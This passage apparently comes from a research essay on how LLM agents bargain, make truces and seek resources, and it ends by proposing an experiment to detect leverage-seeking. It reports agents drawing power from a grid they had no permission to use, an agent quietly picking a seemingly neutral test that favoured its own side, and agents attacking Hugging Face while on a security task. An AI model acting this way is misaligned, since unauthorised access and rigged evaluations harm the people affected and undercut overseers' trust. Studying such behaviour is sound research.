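Only the third contract makes investing profitable for a seller who expects the buyer to be purely selfish. The agents invested in every game under that contract and in none under the others. Yao and colleagues also tried removing the instruction to maximize profit in three settings (no contract and the two options to buy), and it made no difference. When they changed the numbers so that the buyer would buy at the agreed price even without the adaptation, no seller invested, which suggests the agents weren't just copying a textbook answer about options.

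This suggests that the discount Anbarci and Feltovich measured in people may not apply to the newest AI agents. People often share more equally than their fallbacks imply, but the buyers here offered at most 1 for a product worth 22. The results may differ from the house sales because the models are better, or because the rules are simpler and every payoff is written down. Either way, adapting the product helps the buyer and gives the seller nothing to fall back on, so the experiment tests how agents respond to hold-up and only indirectly tests whether they would build leverage.

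Results are mixed on whether agents can agree to stop competing. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had pairs of agents repeatedly choose between attacking and doing nothing. Each agent would do best by attacking while the other did nothing. When the agents didn't know how long the game would last, 65% of games ended in an attack. This fell to 42.5% when they could exchange messages, even though their promises weren't binding. It rose to 100% when they knew which round would be the last.

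Some models also made peace in Anthropic's software conflict. Agents built on Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs, though in some of these an agent had first won by force and then gave up its advantage. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement. No outsider enforced the truces, so the lack of an enforcer doesn't always prevent agreement. Agents that agree to stop fighting can still compete over the rule that settles the conflict. Several Mythos 5 truces involved a contest to see which language ran fastest. The agent assigned to Rust, a language known for speed, looked for a test that would seem neutral but favor Rust, and the losers accepted the result. Neither experiment tested an agreement to stop acquiring resources.

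The third link, from internal leverage to outside resources, appears to be untested in AI agents. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) comes closest, with a simulation in which four agents needed electricity to survive. When their shared battery ran out, all four went to a power grid that they had no permission to use and kept drawing from it. They weren't bargaining over anything and took the electricity to survive, which is the familiar reason to seek resources.

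Paliskara and colleagues mention a real case from 2026 in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Those agents shared the goal of solving a security task, so a team can act outside its bounds without conflicting goals. Even simulations of a common resource have mostly avoided giving agents unequal power. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that earlier designs with language-model agents never gave one agent the right to take everything left in the shared pool.

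A small change to the experiment by Yao and colleagues would test whether an agent seeks outside options to gain leverage within its team. Suppose two agents on a team must divide 10 from a joint project, and one of them decides the split. Before that, the other can spend 3 to find an outside customer who would pay it 6 to work alone. The customer adds nothing to the 10 if the team stays together, but the agent deciding the split would have to offer 6 instead of almost nothing. The other agent would therefore gain about 3 after paying for the search. Researchers could repeat the game with an equal split that neither agent can leave. An agent that looked for the customer only in the first game would be seeking leverage, while one that also looked in the second would have some other reason.
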